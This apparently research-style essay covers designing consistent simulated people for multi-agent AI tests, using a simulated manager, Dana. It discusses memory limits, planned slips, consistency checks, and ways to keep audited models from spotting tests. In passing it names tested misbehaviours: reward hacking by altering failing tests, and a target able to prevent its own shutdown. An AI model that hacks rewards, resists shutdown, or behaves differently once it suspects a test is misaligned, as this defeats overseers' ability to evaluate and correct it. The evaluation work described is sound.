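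Examinees do notice when a simulated patient is inconsistent. In focus groups reported in *The utilization of simulated patients for teaching and learning*, pharmacy students and recent graduates suggested that the same patient sometimes gave different students different answers. Yet practising doctors rarely realise that a simulated patient isn't real. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found three reports of detection rates, all 3%. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten people trained for a week before consulting doctors online, and no doctor voiced any suspicion. But a doctor who meets a simulated patient once has no other conversation to compare, so these results are about local consistency.

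### Why asking a model to forget doesn't work

Language models can remember too well to simulate people accurately. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people and nine models on ten memory tasks. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model repeated all 20 digits of the longest list. The researchers then tried to make the models' scores more like people's. They measured success as 1 minus the distance between the two distributions of scores, so identical distributions would get 1.

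Telling the models to imitate a human participant made no difference on the digit task, and reminding them that human memory is limited helped only a few of them. In another task, participants had to keep track of people who moved from city to city, much as Dana has to keep track of a delivery date. Both instructions made GPT-5.4 less humanlike on that task.

Actually restricting what the model could see worked better. The researchers let it store only four short notes, then hid the original material and made it answer from the notes. This raised one small model's score on the digit task by 0.61. The method was less reliable for longer texts, and it made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6's answers about a Wikipedia passage.

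Even then, the models forgot differently from people. When people got a digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71% of the time. The figure was 56% for models told about limited memory, which often changed one or two digits in the middle of an otherwise correct list. It was 94% for models with four notes, which often dropped the end of the list. A Dana with a four-note memory might therefore forget as often as a human but lose the second half of a meeting.

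Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, studied ordinary conversational failings. They gave models the conversation leading up to each of 300 passages from real meetings and debates, and had them write the next 30 turns. A judge model counted ten kinds of behaviour in the human and simulated versions. The table shows the average count per 30 turns for seven of them.

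| Behaviour | Humans | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1 trained on human meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting oneself | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Evading a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Going off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |

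In both simulated versions, the model wrote one turn at a time. Training on human meetings brought back some human failings, but the model also repeated itself about five times as often as people did.

The researchers also gave the models the list of ten behaviours and told them to match the frequencies in the conversation so far. The judge rated the overall consistency of human conversations at 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 fell from 8.2 with the ordinary prompt to 1.3 with the list, but it scored 9.3 with the same instruction when it wrote all 30 turns at once. GPT-5.1 scored 4.6, close to the human score, but partly because its characters repeatedly misunderstood each other. An evaluator who adds "be a bit forgetful" to Dana's persona therefore can't predict how it will change her behaviour.

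These counts also suggest how often Dana should contradict herself. People contradicted themselves 0.17 times per 30 turns overall and 0.64 times per 30 turns in business meetings. In a smaller comparison of 25 real chats with AI assistants, users contradicted themselves 0.52 times in about 15 turns. If Dana writes 150 messages, these rates give between one and five contradictions in the whole test. The estimate is rough, because the judge and the human annotators hardly agreed on which conversations contained contradictions. It also covers only contradictions within one conversation, and because people have poor destination memory, they would probably make additional ones when talking to different listeners.

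Vague and evasive answers are much more common than contradictions in the human column. The judge overcounts both, but human annotators who checked a sample also found more of them than contradictions. So Dana can seem more human by sometimes writing a vague answer that contradicts nothing, such as "roughly forty, it's in the quote".

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Lost in Simulation* shows what can happen to a test's results when the simulated person is too orderly. The researchers chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, according to how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts. Around 340 people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria then took the customer's place for four tasks each. If $s_i^H$ and $s_i^S$ are the agent's success rates with human and simulated customers at level $i$, and $w_i$ is that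 level's share of the human conversations, the calibration error is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\lvert s_i^H-s_i^S\rvert.$$

On average, the agent did almost as well with US participants (45.2%) as with simulated customers (50%). The 50% figure results from how the researchers chose the tasks. But the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with 39.0%. Part of this mismatch is probably chance, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row might succeed on the sixth attempt with the same simulated customer.

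Across all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns and asked questions in 18.8%, about twice as often as people did. In 45 failed conversations with people, the researchers blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures, compared with 40.0% in 45 failed conversations with simulated customers. They attribute the difference to people's misunderstandings, ambiguity and partial compliance. A test with a flawless Dana would miss many of those failures.

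Simulated people also have no single human standard to copy. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of US speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

People also change when an agent treats them badly. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations between 897 people and a shopping assistant. About a fifth of the tasks went to a deliberately unhelpful and confusing version, and reported frustration more than doubled in those tasks. According to Meshi and Goldman's shorter account, also called *ConvApparel* (2026), a simulated shopper working only from a prompt stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. Simulators built on human conversations showed more frustration, even when those conversations came only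 from the good assistant.

None of the simulators passed for human, however. A model trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time. A simple program using only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time, so Dana's vocabulary could still reveal that she is simulated, even if she is forgetful. A model without this training was right only 57% of the time. Agents under test haven't been trained to detect Dana either, but they may have more information about simulated people than that model had.

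### Four reasons for two different answers

When the simulator deliberately has Dana give two agents different answers, there are four possible reasons: she forgot something, changed her mind, chose her words tactfully, or lied. The agents can't see the reason, but the simulator has to track it. For each matter, it can record the truth, what Dana believes, and what she has said to each listener. Her commitment ledger already holds the last of these.

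| Reason | Truth | Dana's belief | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forgetting | The order is for 40 scanners | It is for 30 | "30" |
| A changed mind | She wanted one delivery until Wednesday and has wanted two since | The same | "One" on Monday, "two" on Thursday |
| Tact | Norvik's quote is careless | The same | "Their quote's a mess" to the buying agent, "the quote needs more detail" to the contracts agent |
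| Lying | The budget is $48,000 | The same | "$45,000" to the buying agent, so that it bargains harder |

The belief entry lets an evaluator tell lies from mistakes. Suppose the budget is $48,000, but Dana believes it is $51,000 and deliberately understates it by $3,000 to the buying agent. She says "$48,000", which is true but which she believes is false. An evaluator who compared her words only with the truth would miss the lie. The three entries also help find faults in the simulator. If Dana says something that conflicts with her belief and nobody planned a lie, the model has made a mistake.

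Code should make Dana forget by changing her belief entry before the model drafts a reply. The model then reports the changed entry without being instructed to act forgetful. All of Dana's conversations use the same belief, so she tells every agent "30" until something corrects her. A believable error also needs a source, such as an earlier quote for 30 scanners. To simulate a lapse of destination memory, where Dana forgets whom she told, the code leaves the quantity alone and removes a listener from her copy of the ledger, while the simulator keeps the full version.

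When a simulated person changes their mind, the event record needs to contain a cause, just as it does when their attitude changes. People also often work out what they want as they go. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 human conversations about planning tasks with 1,856 simulated ones. People more often built up a request step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts. Dana could similarly ask for "a few dozen scanners" on Friday and settle on 40 after talking to Omar.

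The planning call that already decides what each listener may hear should also handle tact. The wording can vary by listener, but every version must fit what Dana believes. Dana can say "the quote needs more detail", but "the quote is excellent" would be a lie.

Lies need the most preparation, though most tests don't require any. Gopie and MacLeod mention liars as people who especially need to remember what they told to whom. The evaluators have to decide in advance what Dana will lie about, to whom and why, and what she will do if somebody confronts her. The simulator then records the false figure in her ledger like any other statement.

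### One slip and its repair

Norvik's first quote was for 30 scanners, and the final order is for 40. The evaluators have scheduled one slip for Wednesday.

| Time | What happens | Truth | Dana's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:05 | Dana emails the buying agent: "We're ordering 40." | 40 | 40 |
| Wed 11:00 | Code replaces her belief with the figure from the first quote | 40 | 30 |
| Wed 11:20 | In a meeting, she tells the contracts agent, "Thirty, I think." | 40 | 30 |
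| Wed 11:50 | In chat, she tells the scheduling agent, "30, so half a day for the installers" | 40 | 30 |
| Wed 14:05 | The contracts agent sends her a copy of Monday's email and asks which figure is right | 40 | 40 |
| Wed 14:06 | Dana replies, "40, sorry. 30 was their first quote." | 40 | 40 |

Her belief changes at 14:05 because she has seen written evidence. If the contracts agent only asked, "Wasn't it 40?", she shouldn't simply agree, because she would again be confirming whatever the last speaker suggested. She could write "let me check", and the simulator could let her open the quote before she answers.

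The repair is still incomplete, because the scheduling agent has booked the installers for half a day. The ledger shows that this agent was told "30", so a careful Dana would write to it straight away. But if the evaluators have also given her a lapse of destination memory, she believes she told only the contracts agent and writes to nobody else. The evaluators can then see whether the contracts agent passes the correction on.

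A planned error needs a deadline for correction in case no agent asks about it. Dana is due to sign the order by noon on Thursday, so she can reread it that morning and correct herself. Without a deadline, the error could ruin the rest of the run.

The slip is the same in every run, so evaluators can compare how different agents handle it. They can also find its cause in the record. If Dana had told the scheduling agent "35", that would have been a fault in the simulator, because neither the truth nor her belief was 35.

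### When a reliable person is the better choice

Deliberate errors make scoring harder. If the scheduling agent books installers for 30 scanners, an automatic check of the final booking will mark it wrong, even though the agent did what Dana asked. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring each agent against what it had seen or could have looked up. An agent made a mistake if it ignored Monday's email, but not if it had no access to it. Somebody has to make this judgment for every slip, which takes more work than comparing a database with one correct outcome.

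Extra randomness is a smaller problem. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs without a slip and 50% of runs with one, and a fifth of the runs contain a slip, so its average success rate is 74%. Fixing in advance which runs contain the slip, instead of leaving it to chance, reduces the variance of that average by only about 7%.

Slips could also make the agents suspicious of the test or of each other, since an agent may take Dana's mistake for another agent's lie. Nobody has measured whether planned slips make a simulated person more or less convincing. An error about the one number the task depends on might well look like a trap. Dana would probably seem more natural if she also got a few unimportant things wrong, such as the name of a meeting room, but the evaluators would have to track those errors too.

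A simple, reliable Dana is therefore better for many tests. If the aim is to compare the basic abilities of twenty models, her mistakes add work without helping the comparison. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found the simulated ones more uniform and cooperative, and less likely to push back when a conversation went wrong. Its researchers still consider them valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models, as long as evaluators check claims about real users with real people. A reliable Dana is also safer for testing honesty or trust between agents, unless the test is about how the agents handle mistakes.

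A forgetful Dana is worth the effort when the evaluators want to know whether agents notice a wrong instruction, check it and tell the others. Before adding slips, the evaluators should measure how often Dana contradicts herself unintentionally. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, the agents would already hear one wrong answer per run on average. Without the three entries, a single planned slip would be hard to tell from an unintended error.

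Meshi and Goldman consider it an open question how realistic a simulated user has to be to train a good agent, and the same question applies to testing one. Until someone answers it, evaluators can start with a Dana who is reliable but doesn't know everything. She can answer late, be vague and admit she would have to look something up, all without contradicting herself.

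## How is consistency tested before, during and after a run?

Evaluators can check Dana for unplanned contradictions before, during or after a run. An interview beforehand is easy to repeat, but only a check during the run can stop a contradiction from reaching an agent. A review afterwards is the only one of the three that covers the questions the agents actually asked.

### Interviewing Dana in advance

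For the interview, the evaluators invent several agents, such as one that emails Dana, one that chats with her and one that meets her. These agents can follow a script, since nobody is measuring their behaviour. The agents ask about facts in her persona, facts that nobody has written down, promises, and things she can't know. Each agent words its questions differently, and some questions suggest a wrong answer to see whether she agrees. The evaluators should also send two requests for the same money a few seconds apart, because questions asked one at a time won't reveal a missing lock.

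The closest published method is the interrogation by Kim and colleagues. It uses principles from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities: ask follow-up questions that build on earlier answers, confront the suspect with outside facts, and ask for the same story again. Their questioner asks ten fixed questions and forty follow-ups, and a judge model compares each answer with everything the person said earlier. For Dana, the follow-ups could come from different agents. If she tells the email agent that she visited Norvik's warehouse in March, the chat agent could ask who showed her round. This is only a proposal, and no published test seems to spread its questions over several agents.

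The score has to penalise evasion, or a Dana who answers everything with "let me check" will look perfect. One group of Kim and colleagues' personas avoided contradictions in 98% of answers, more than the human volunteers did (94%), but gave a real answer only 38% of the time, compared with 86% for the humans. The researchers therefore combine the share of real answers $s$ and the share without contradictions $c$ into

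$$\frac{2sc}{s+c},$$

which is low if either share is low. The humans averaged 0.90 and this group 0.53. (Abdulhai and colleagues' persona measures could score the same interviews for personality.)

If 2% of Dana's answers are wrong and the errors are independent, she has a 5% chance of answering 150 questions without a mistake. So if she makes no mistakes in a 150-question interview, the evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence only that her error rate is below about 2%. In the earlier example, that rate was enough to cause a disagreement in most runs. In general, $n$ answers without a mistake put the 95% upper limit at about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.4% takes about 750 such answers.

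Each interview should use a copy of Dana's memory that the evaluators delete afterwards. Otherwise, she may mention the fictitious agents during the real run.

### Planting a fact

The evaluators can also plant a unique fact in one conversation and watch for it in the others. A price of $41,870 works better than $42,000, because Dana might guess the round number.

| Where the evaluators plant the fact | What Dana should do | Likely cause if she doesn't |
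|---|---|---|
| An email between the supplier and its lawyer | Never use it | Her prompt includes events she didn't witness |
| A confidential email to her | Take it into account but tell nobody | The filter on what each listener may hear is faulty |
| An open remark to her in a meeting | Repeat it to any colleague who asks | Her conversations don't share a memory |

The open remark is necessary because a Dana with no memory would keep both secrets.

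Afterwards, the evaluators search for the figure in her messages and in the prompts that her model received. If it is in a prompt that shouldn't contain it, the simulator has a fault, even if the model didn't mention the figure this time. A text search will miss a leak that influences her advice without her stating the figure, such as when she recommends pushing harder on the price. To find such a leak, the evaluators can run the scenario several times with each of two secret prices, $41,870 and $47,310. If the price she recommends changes with the secret price, the secret is reaching her. Zhang's paired scenes, which differ only in a hidden fact, use the same principle, but nobody seems to have applied it to a person with several conversations.

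### Checking drafts during the run

The earlier calculation assumed that checking drafts against Dana's ledger catches four wrong answers in five. Evaluators can measure the rate by taking 50 correct replies, changing a date, sum or name in each, and giving them to the checker. If it catches 40, its true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The test also needs unaltered replies, since a checker that rejects everything would catch all the errors.

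This procedure is a proposal. The best-documented published checks are in Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, and they test for realism rather than consistency. Petri uses three models: an auditor, a judge and a target, which is the agent under test. The auditor receives a short instruction, called a seed, which describes the behaviour to look for. It invents a scenario and supplies everything around the target, including the user, any colleagues and the results of tool calls. The judge scores the transcript at the end. Because one auditor writes for everybody and there is only one target, only one agent's view has to be kept consistent.

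Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter. Before the target sees each of the auditor's messages, a separate model call checks it and requests a rewrite if it seems implausible. The filter has to allow some oddities, because a test may need to give the target unusual authority or access to secrets. It tries to remove avoidable clues, which Anthropic says include implausible user behaviour and inconsistent tool responses. On Claude models, the filter alone reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, rewritten seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. However, the changes also made the opportunities to misbehave so inconspicuous that some targets missed them.

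### Measuring realism

A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so researchers also measure whether it could tell a test from real use if asked. They show a judge model one transcript of each and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the test transcript.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from. They used five scenarios about reward hacking, which here means changing a test that a program fails instead of fixing the program. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge was much less likely to call the transcripts too clean, but it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to track. If the same holds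 for a simulated office, adding realistic documents and colleagues will make a good event record more important.

The resources helped less when the scenario itself looked like a test. In one scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was near zero even with the resources. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources brought it to 19.3%.

Realistic prompts alone don't help much either. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor examples of real users' messages for chat scenarios, but its opening messages became barely more convincing. Even after a convincing opening, a harmful scenario or an unnatural escalation is still noticeable.

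*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes critique refinement, a method that uses more computation on each of the auditor's messages. The auditor writes four drafts. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and another copy picks the more realistic of the two versions. After two rounds, the four remaining drafts compete in a knockout, and the winner goes to the target.

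| Target | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The audits also strayed further from the behaviour they were supposed to test. GPT-5.5's score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73, and the other three models' scores fell less. As a critic, GPT-5.5 took the purpose of the test into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

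Critique refinement could make Dana less consistent, because the critic reads only what one agent has seen. For example, the critic might suggest that a real manager would explain the late delivery, and Dana might then blame a strike at the port in the new draft, which may contradict what she told another agent. The draft should therefore be checked against the record after any revision for realism, and only the message she sends should go into her ledger.

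In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut a real recorded session between a programmer and a coding agent at a natural point, and an auditor continues it as the programmer. In 90 of these continuation audits, the win rate was 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions they came from and 29% for audits that Petri's auditor invented from scratch. In all 900 audits, no target stated that it was being tested, and five seemed unsure.

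The auditor wrote for at most three exchanges, so it had little chance to contradict anything. To use this method for Dana, evaluators would need a real company's email, chat and meeting records, and permission to use them. They would have to cut every conversation at the same moment and list what the real manager had already promised. Continuation audits also don't guarantee a useful test. In some of Lim and Neo's runs, the target never encountered the opportunity to misbehave.

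### What a win rate leaves out

The judge's verdict depends on the order in which evaluators present the transcripts. In a study of ten Petri transcripts and ten real ones, Menon found that a Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the test transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Evaluators can correct for this by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

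Test transcripts had a higher win rate when judges compared them with real ones in pairs than when judges scored each transcript separately. With separate scores from 0 to 10, every test transcript scored lower than every real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. In pairs, with the order balanced, the tests won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Kissane and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.5, so their 32.8% may overstate how realistic the audits were. The increase from 4.6% to 32.8% is more trustworthy because the same judge produced both figures.

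Improving realism can also change the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave the auditor a real codebase in four pairings of auditor and target. Reward-hacking scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Scores in the other two pairings were already near the minimum. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in their experiment. Evaluators who improve Dana halfway through a study should repeat the earlier runs, because a change in the results may come from the simulator.

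### Why one transcript is not enough

Petri's judge and the judges behind the realism win rate read one test transcript at a time. No judge that works this way can see a cross-agent contradiction, however capable it is. Consider three runs that differ only in the scanner budget Dana gives:

| | To the buying agent | To the contracts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Run B | $48,000 | $55,000 |
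| Run C | $55,000 | $55,000 |

Suppose the agents haven't told each other what Dana said. The buying agent's transcript is then identical in runs A and B, and the contracts agent's is identical in runs B and C. If the judge rejects either transcript from run B, it must also reject the same transcript from run A or C, where Dana was consistent. If it accepts both, it misses the contradiction. It can find the conflict in a single transcript only after an agent has forwarded the other figure.

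A high or low realism win rate doesn't directly show whether Dana contradicts herself across conversations. To check that, the judge needs all the views, or a list of claims taken from all of them.

### Comparing all the views after the run

The most thorough test is to collect everything the simulated people said and look for conflicts. No published procedure seems to do this when several agents are involved, but most of the parts needed for one exist.

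1. The evaluators collect every statement by a simulated person, with its speaker, listeners, channel and time. If an agent reports what Dana said, that is the agent's statement, not hers.
2. A model splits the statements into single claims. "We need 40, delivered in May" becomes one claim about the quantity and one about the date.
3. It labels each claim as a statement, promise, piece of advice or hypothetical, and notes whether its subject can have more than one value.
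4. Software groups the claims that concern the same matter.
5. A judge model decides whether the claims in each group can all be true, first in pairs and then together.
6. Code compares each conflict with the truth, what Dana believed and what she had learned by then.
7. The evaluators list which agents heard each side of the conflict and whether they exchanged it.
8. A person reviews the remaining conflicts and a random sample of the groups that passed.

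Published methods split, label, group and judge claims, but only for single conversations or pairs of texts. It is also common for people to review a sample. Three steps are proposals: recording who each claim was made to, checking conflicts against Dana's beliefs, and tracing who could have noticed those conflicts.

Evaluators can split statements into claims by adapting the instructions from *CIG* (2026), which measures how much information each remark adds to a group discussion. Under these instructions, a model extracts the smallest claims that can be true or false and that make sense without the conversation. It also drops hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", which would be a mistake for Dana because "Thirty, I think" would become a firm thirty. The instructions also discourage descriptions of the act of speaking, so evaluators should explicitly ask for promises.

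The labels come from *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026), which checks conversations between one user and one assistant. Its software stores each claim with its time and compares only claims of the same kind, so it doesn't treat advice as contradicting a statement of fact. It also separates subjects that allow only one value, such as Dana's date of birth, from those that allow several, such as her suppliers.

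Grouping comes before judging because models are much better at recognising a conflict than at finding one. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, gave 14 open-weight models two accounts of the same subject and asked them to extract every conflicting pair of passages. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of extracted pairs that were correct and the share of real conflicts found, was only 48.58%. Even small models did much better when the researchers supplied the pairs and asked only how the passages in each pair were related. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, so today's strongest models may find more conflicts, but they would probably also benefit from shorter lists.

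Grouping also saves work. If the simulated people make 300 claims, there are 44,850 possible pairs to compare, but sorting the claims into 60 groups of five leaves only 600. The risk is that two conflicting claims end up in different groups, where nobody compares them. Hossain and Karmaker handled a similar risk in building their test set by having two models propose as many candidate pairs as possible and three models vote on each, since voting can remove a false candidate but can't restore a missing one. Evaluators can likewise put a claim in two groups when they're unsure where it belongs.

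The judge should quote the words that conflict, and a program should check that the quotes exist. *Trilemma* did this for two of its judges, found exact matches for 253 of 254 quotes from one and 242 of 244 from the other, and checked the three exceptions by hand.

### False alarms

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms, because real conflicts are rare. Suppose 3 of the 600 pairs really conflict, and the judge catches 90% of real conflicts but also flags 2% of harmless pairs. On average, it will flag about 15 pairs, and fewer than three of them will be real conflicts. If three such judges decide by majority vote and their errors are independent, they will flag between three and four pairs on average, and about four in five will be real conflicts. Three calls to the same model will help less, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

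Changed facts, such as Norvik's new delivery date, can cause false alarms. Shil and Samui's software tries to recognise these changes from the conversation. Dana's simulator can do better by checking when she learned the new date. If she gives anyone the old date after that, the conflict is real unless the evaluators planned the mistake.

Tact is harder to distinguish from contradiction. Dana's blunt and polite descriptions of Norvik's quote differ in tone, but both can be true. The judge's prompt can include Hossain and Karmaker's definition of a conflict, which excludes differences in wording, tone, emphasis or level of detail.

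Consistency checks need a rule for how closely an exact number must match a vague one. "Roughly forty" fits 38 or 42 but not 30. "Next week" depends on the day Dana said it, so the software should convert it to dates before comparing statements. Two exact figures can differ without conflicting if they refer to different things, such as a budget of $48,000 for the scanners and one of $55,000 that includes installation. If the record doesn't show which budget Dana meant, the reviewer should mark the pair as unclear.

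The reviewer also needs to look at groups that the judge passed. Otherwise, the evaluators will learn how many alarms were false but not how many contradictions the procedure missed.

### An experiment with planted contradictions

None of these tests measures how a contradiction affects the agents. To measure this, researchers could run Dana's purchase in six versions, with zero, one or four planted contradictions, each with and without contact between the agents. In the versions with one contradiction, Dana tells the buying agent that the budget is $48,000 and the contracts agent that it is $55,000. The versions with four could add contradictions about a date, a promise and the outcome of a meeting.

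The contradictory messages should be scripted, and Dana should otherwise be as reliable as possible. The researchers would swap which agent hears which figure from run to run and make sure that both figures arrive before the agents have to decide. In a version of *Trilemma* that offered Alice's agent an excuse, the agent often decided before it had all the relevant information, so that paper's researchers had to change the timing of its instructions.

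Agents without contact can't compare Dana's answers, so a contradiction shouldn't affect them. If it does, one of the figures may look strange by itself. Let $Y_{k,c}$ be the share of runs in which an agent suspects a test, with $k$ contradictions and with contact ($c=1$) or without it ($c=0$). The effect of discovering one contradiction is then

$$(Y_{1,1}-Y_{0,1})-(Y_{1,0}-Y_{0,0}).$$

The subtraction removes any effect of the figures themselves or of contact alone. In another useful control, Dana would give two budgets but explain that the finance department had raised the first one. That would show whether agents react to the contradiction or just to having two numbers.

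The researchers would score several outcomes:

- **Stated suspicion.** A judge searches the agents' reasoning and messages for signs that they suspect a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a judge scoring only this matched human labels better than one scoring many things at once.
- **Blame of peers.** A judge lists every point where an agent doubts another agent, as in *Trilemma*. Since the researchers know that Dana caused the conflict, they can count how many of these accusations are false.
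- **Behaviour.** The researchers record whether the agents ask Dana about the conflict, check the budget, keep cooperating, finish the purchase and stay honest.
- **Noticing.** After the run, the researchers ask a copy of each agent what the budget is and whether it has heard any other figure. This separates agents that missed the contradiction from those that took it for an ordinary slip.

Suppose suspicion appears in 10% of runs without a contradiction and 20% of runs with one. The experiment would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The double comparison in the formula would need about 340 runs of each of its four versions, or 1,360 in total. *Trilemma* used ten runs per model and setting. With ten runs per version, even a rise from no runs showing suspicion to four would not be statistically significant.

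These calculations count runs rather than agents, because agents that talk to each other aren't independent. They also apply to one model at a time. Suspicion varied so much between models in *Trilemma* that averaging across several models could hide a large effect in one of them.

### Repair, explain or discard

When evaluators find an unplanned contradiction in a draft message, they can rewrite the message. If an agent has already read it, they can rewind the simulation, let Dana explain the mistake, or leave the run out of the results.

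Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation. Kissane and colleagues told it to do so whenever the target voiced suspicion of a test, and then to rewrite the preceding message. The final transcripts contained fewer voiced suspicions, but the researchers later abandoned the approach. It risks keeping runs in which the target suspects a test without saying so. A rule that rewinds after a contradiction, whether or not anyone has noticed it, avoids that bias.

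Rewinding is harder with several agents. If the buying agent has forwarded Dana's email, the simulator can't erase it from only one inbox. It has to restore every agent, mailbox, file and memory to the moment before she sent it, which requires regular snapshots of the whole simulation. This also discards any useful work the agents did after that moment.

An explanation takes less work and is often more natural. Dana can write, "Sorry, 55 was last year's budget. It's 48." The explanation has to fit the record, and she should send it to everyone who heard the wrong figure. From then on, the run includes a human error, so the evaluators should label the run and analyse it with those that contain planned slips. Some faults have no good explanation. If Dana has revealed the lawyer's confidential price, an apology won't explain how she knew it, and inventing a source would add another false fact.

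Evaluators should discard a run if the fault could have changed the behaviour they are measuring. Naming the wrong meeting room hardly matters in a test of bookkeeping, but a contradiction about who approved an order could ruin a test of trust. Evaluators should write their rule for discarding runs before looking at the results. If they discard only the runs in which agents noticed a contradiction, they will remove the most attentive agents from the sample.

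Even a rule for discarding runs based only on the simulator's faults can favour some agents over others, because an agent that asks Dana more questions gives her more chances to make a mistake. If 2% of her answers are wrong, discarding every run with a wrong answer would remove 18% of runs for an agent that asks 10 questions and 55% for one that asks 40. Evaluators should therefore report the results with and without these runs, along with how many runs were discarded for each agent.
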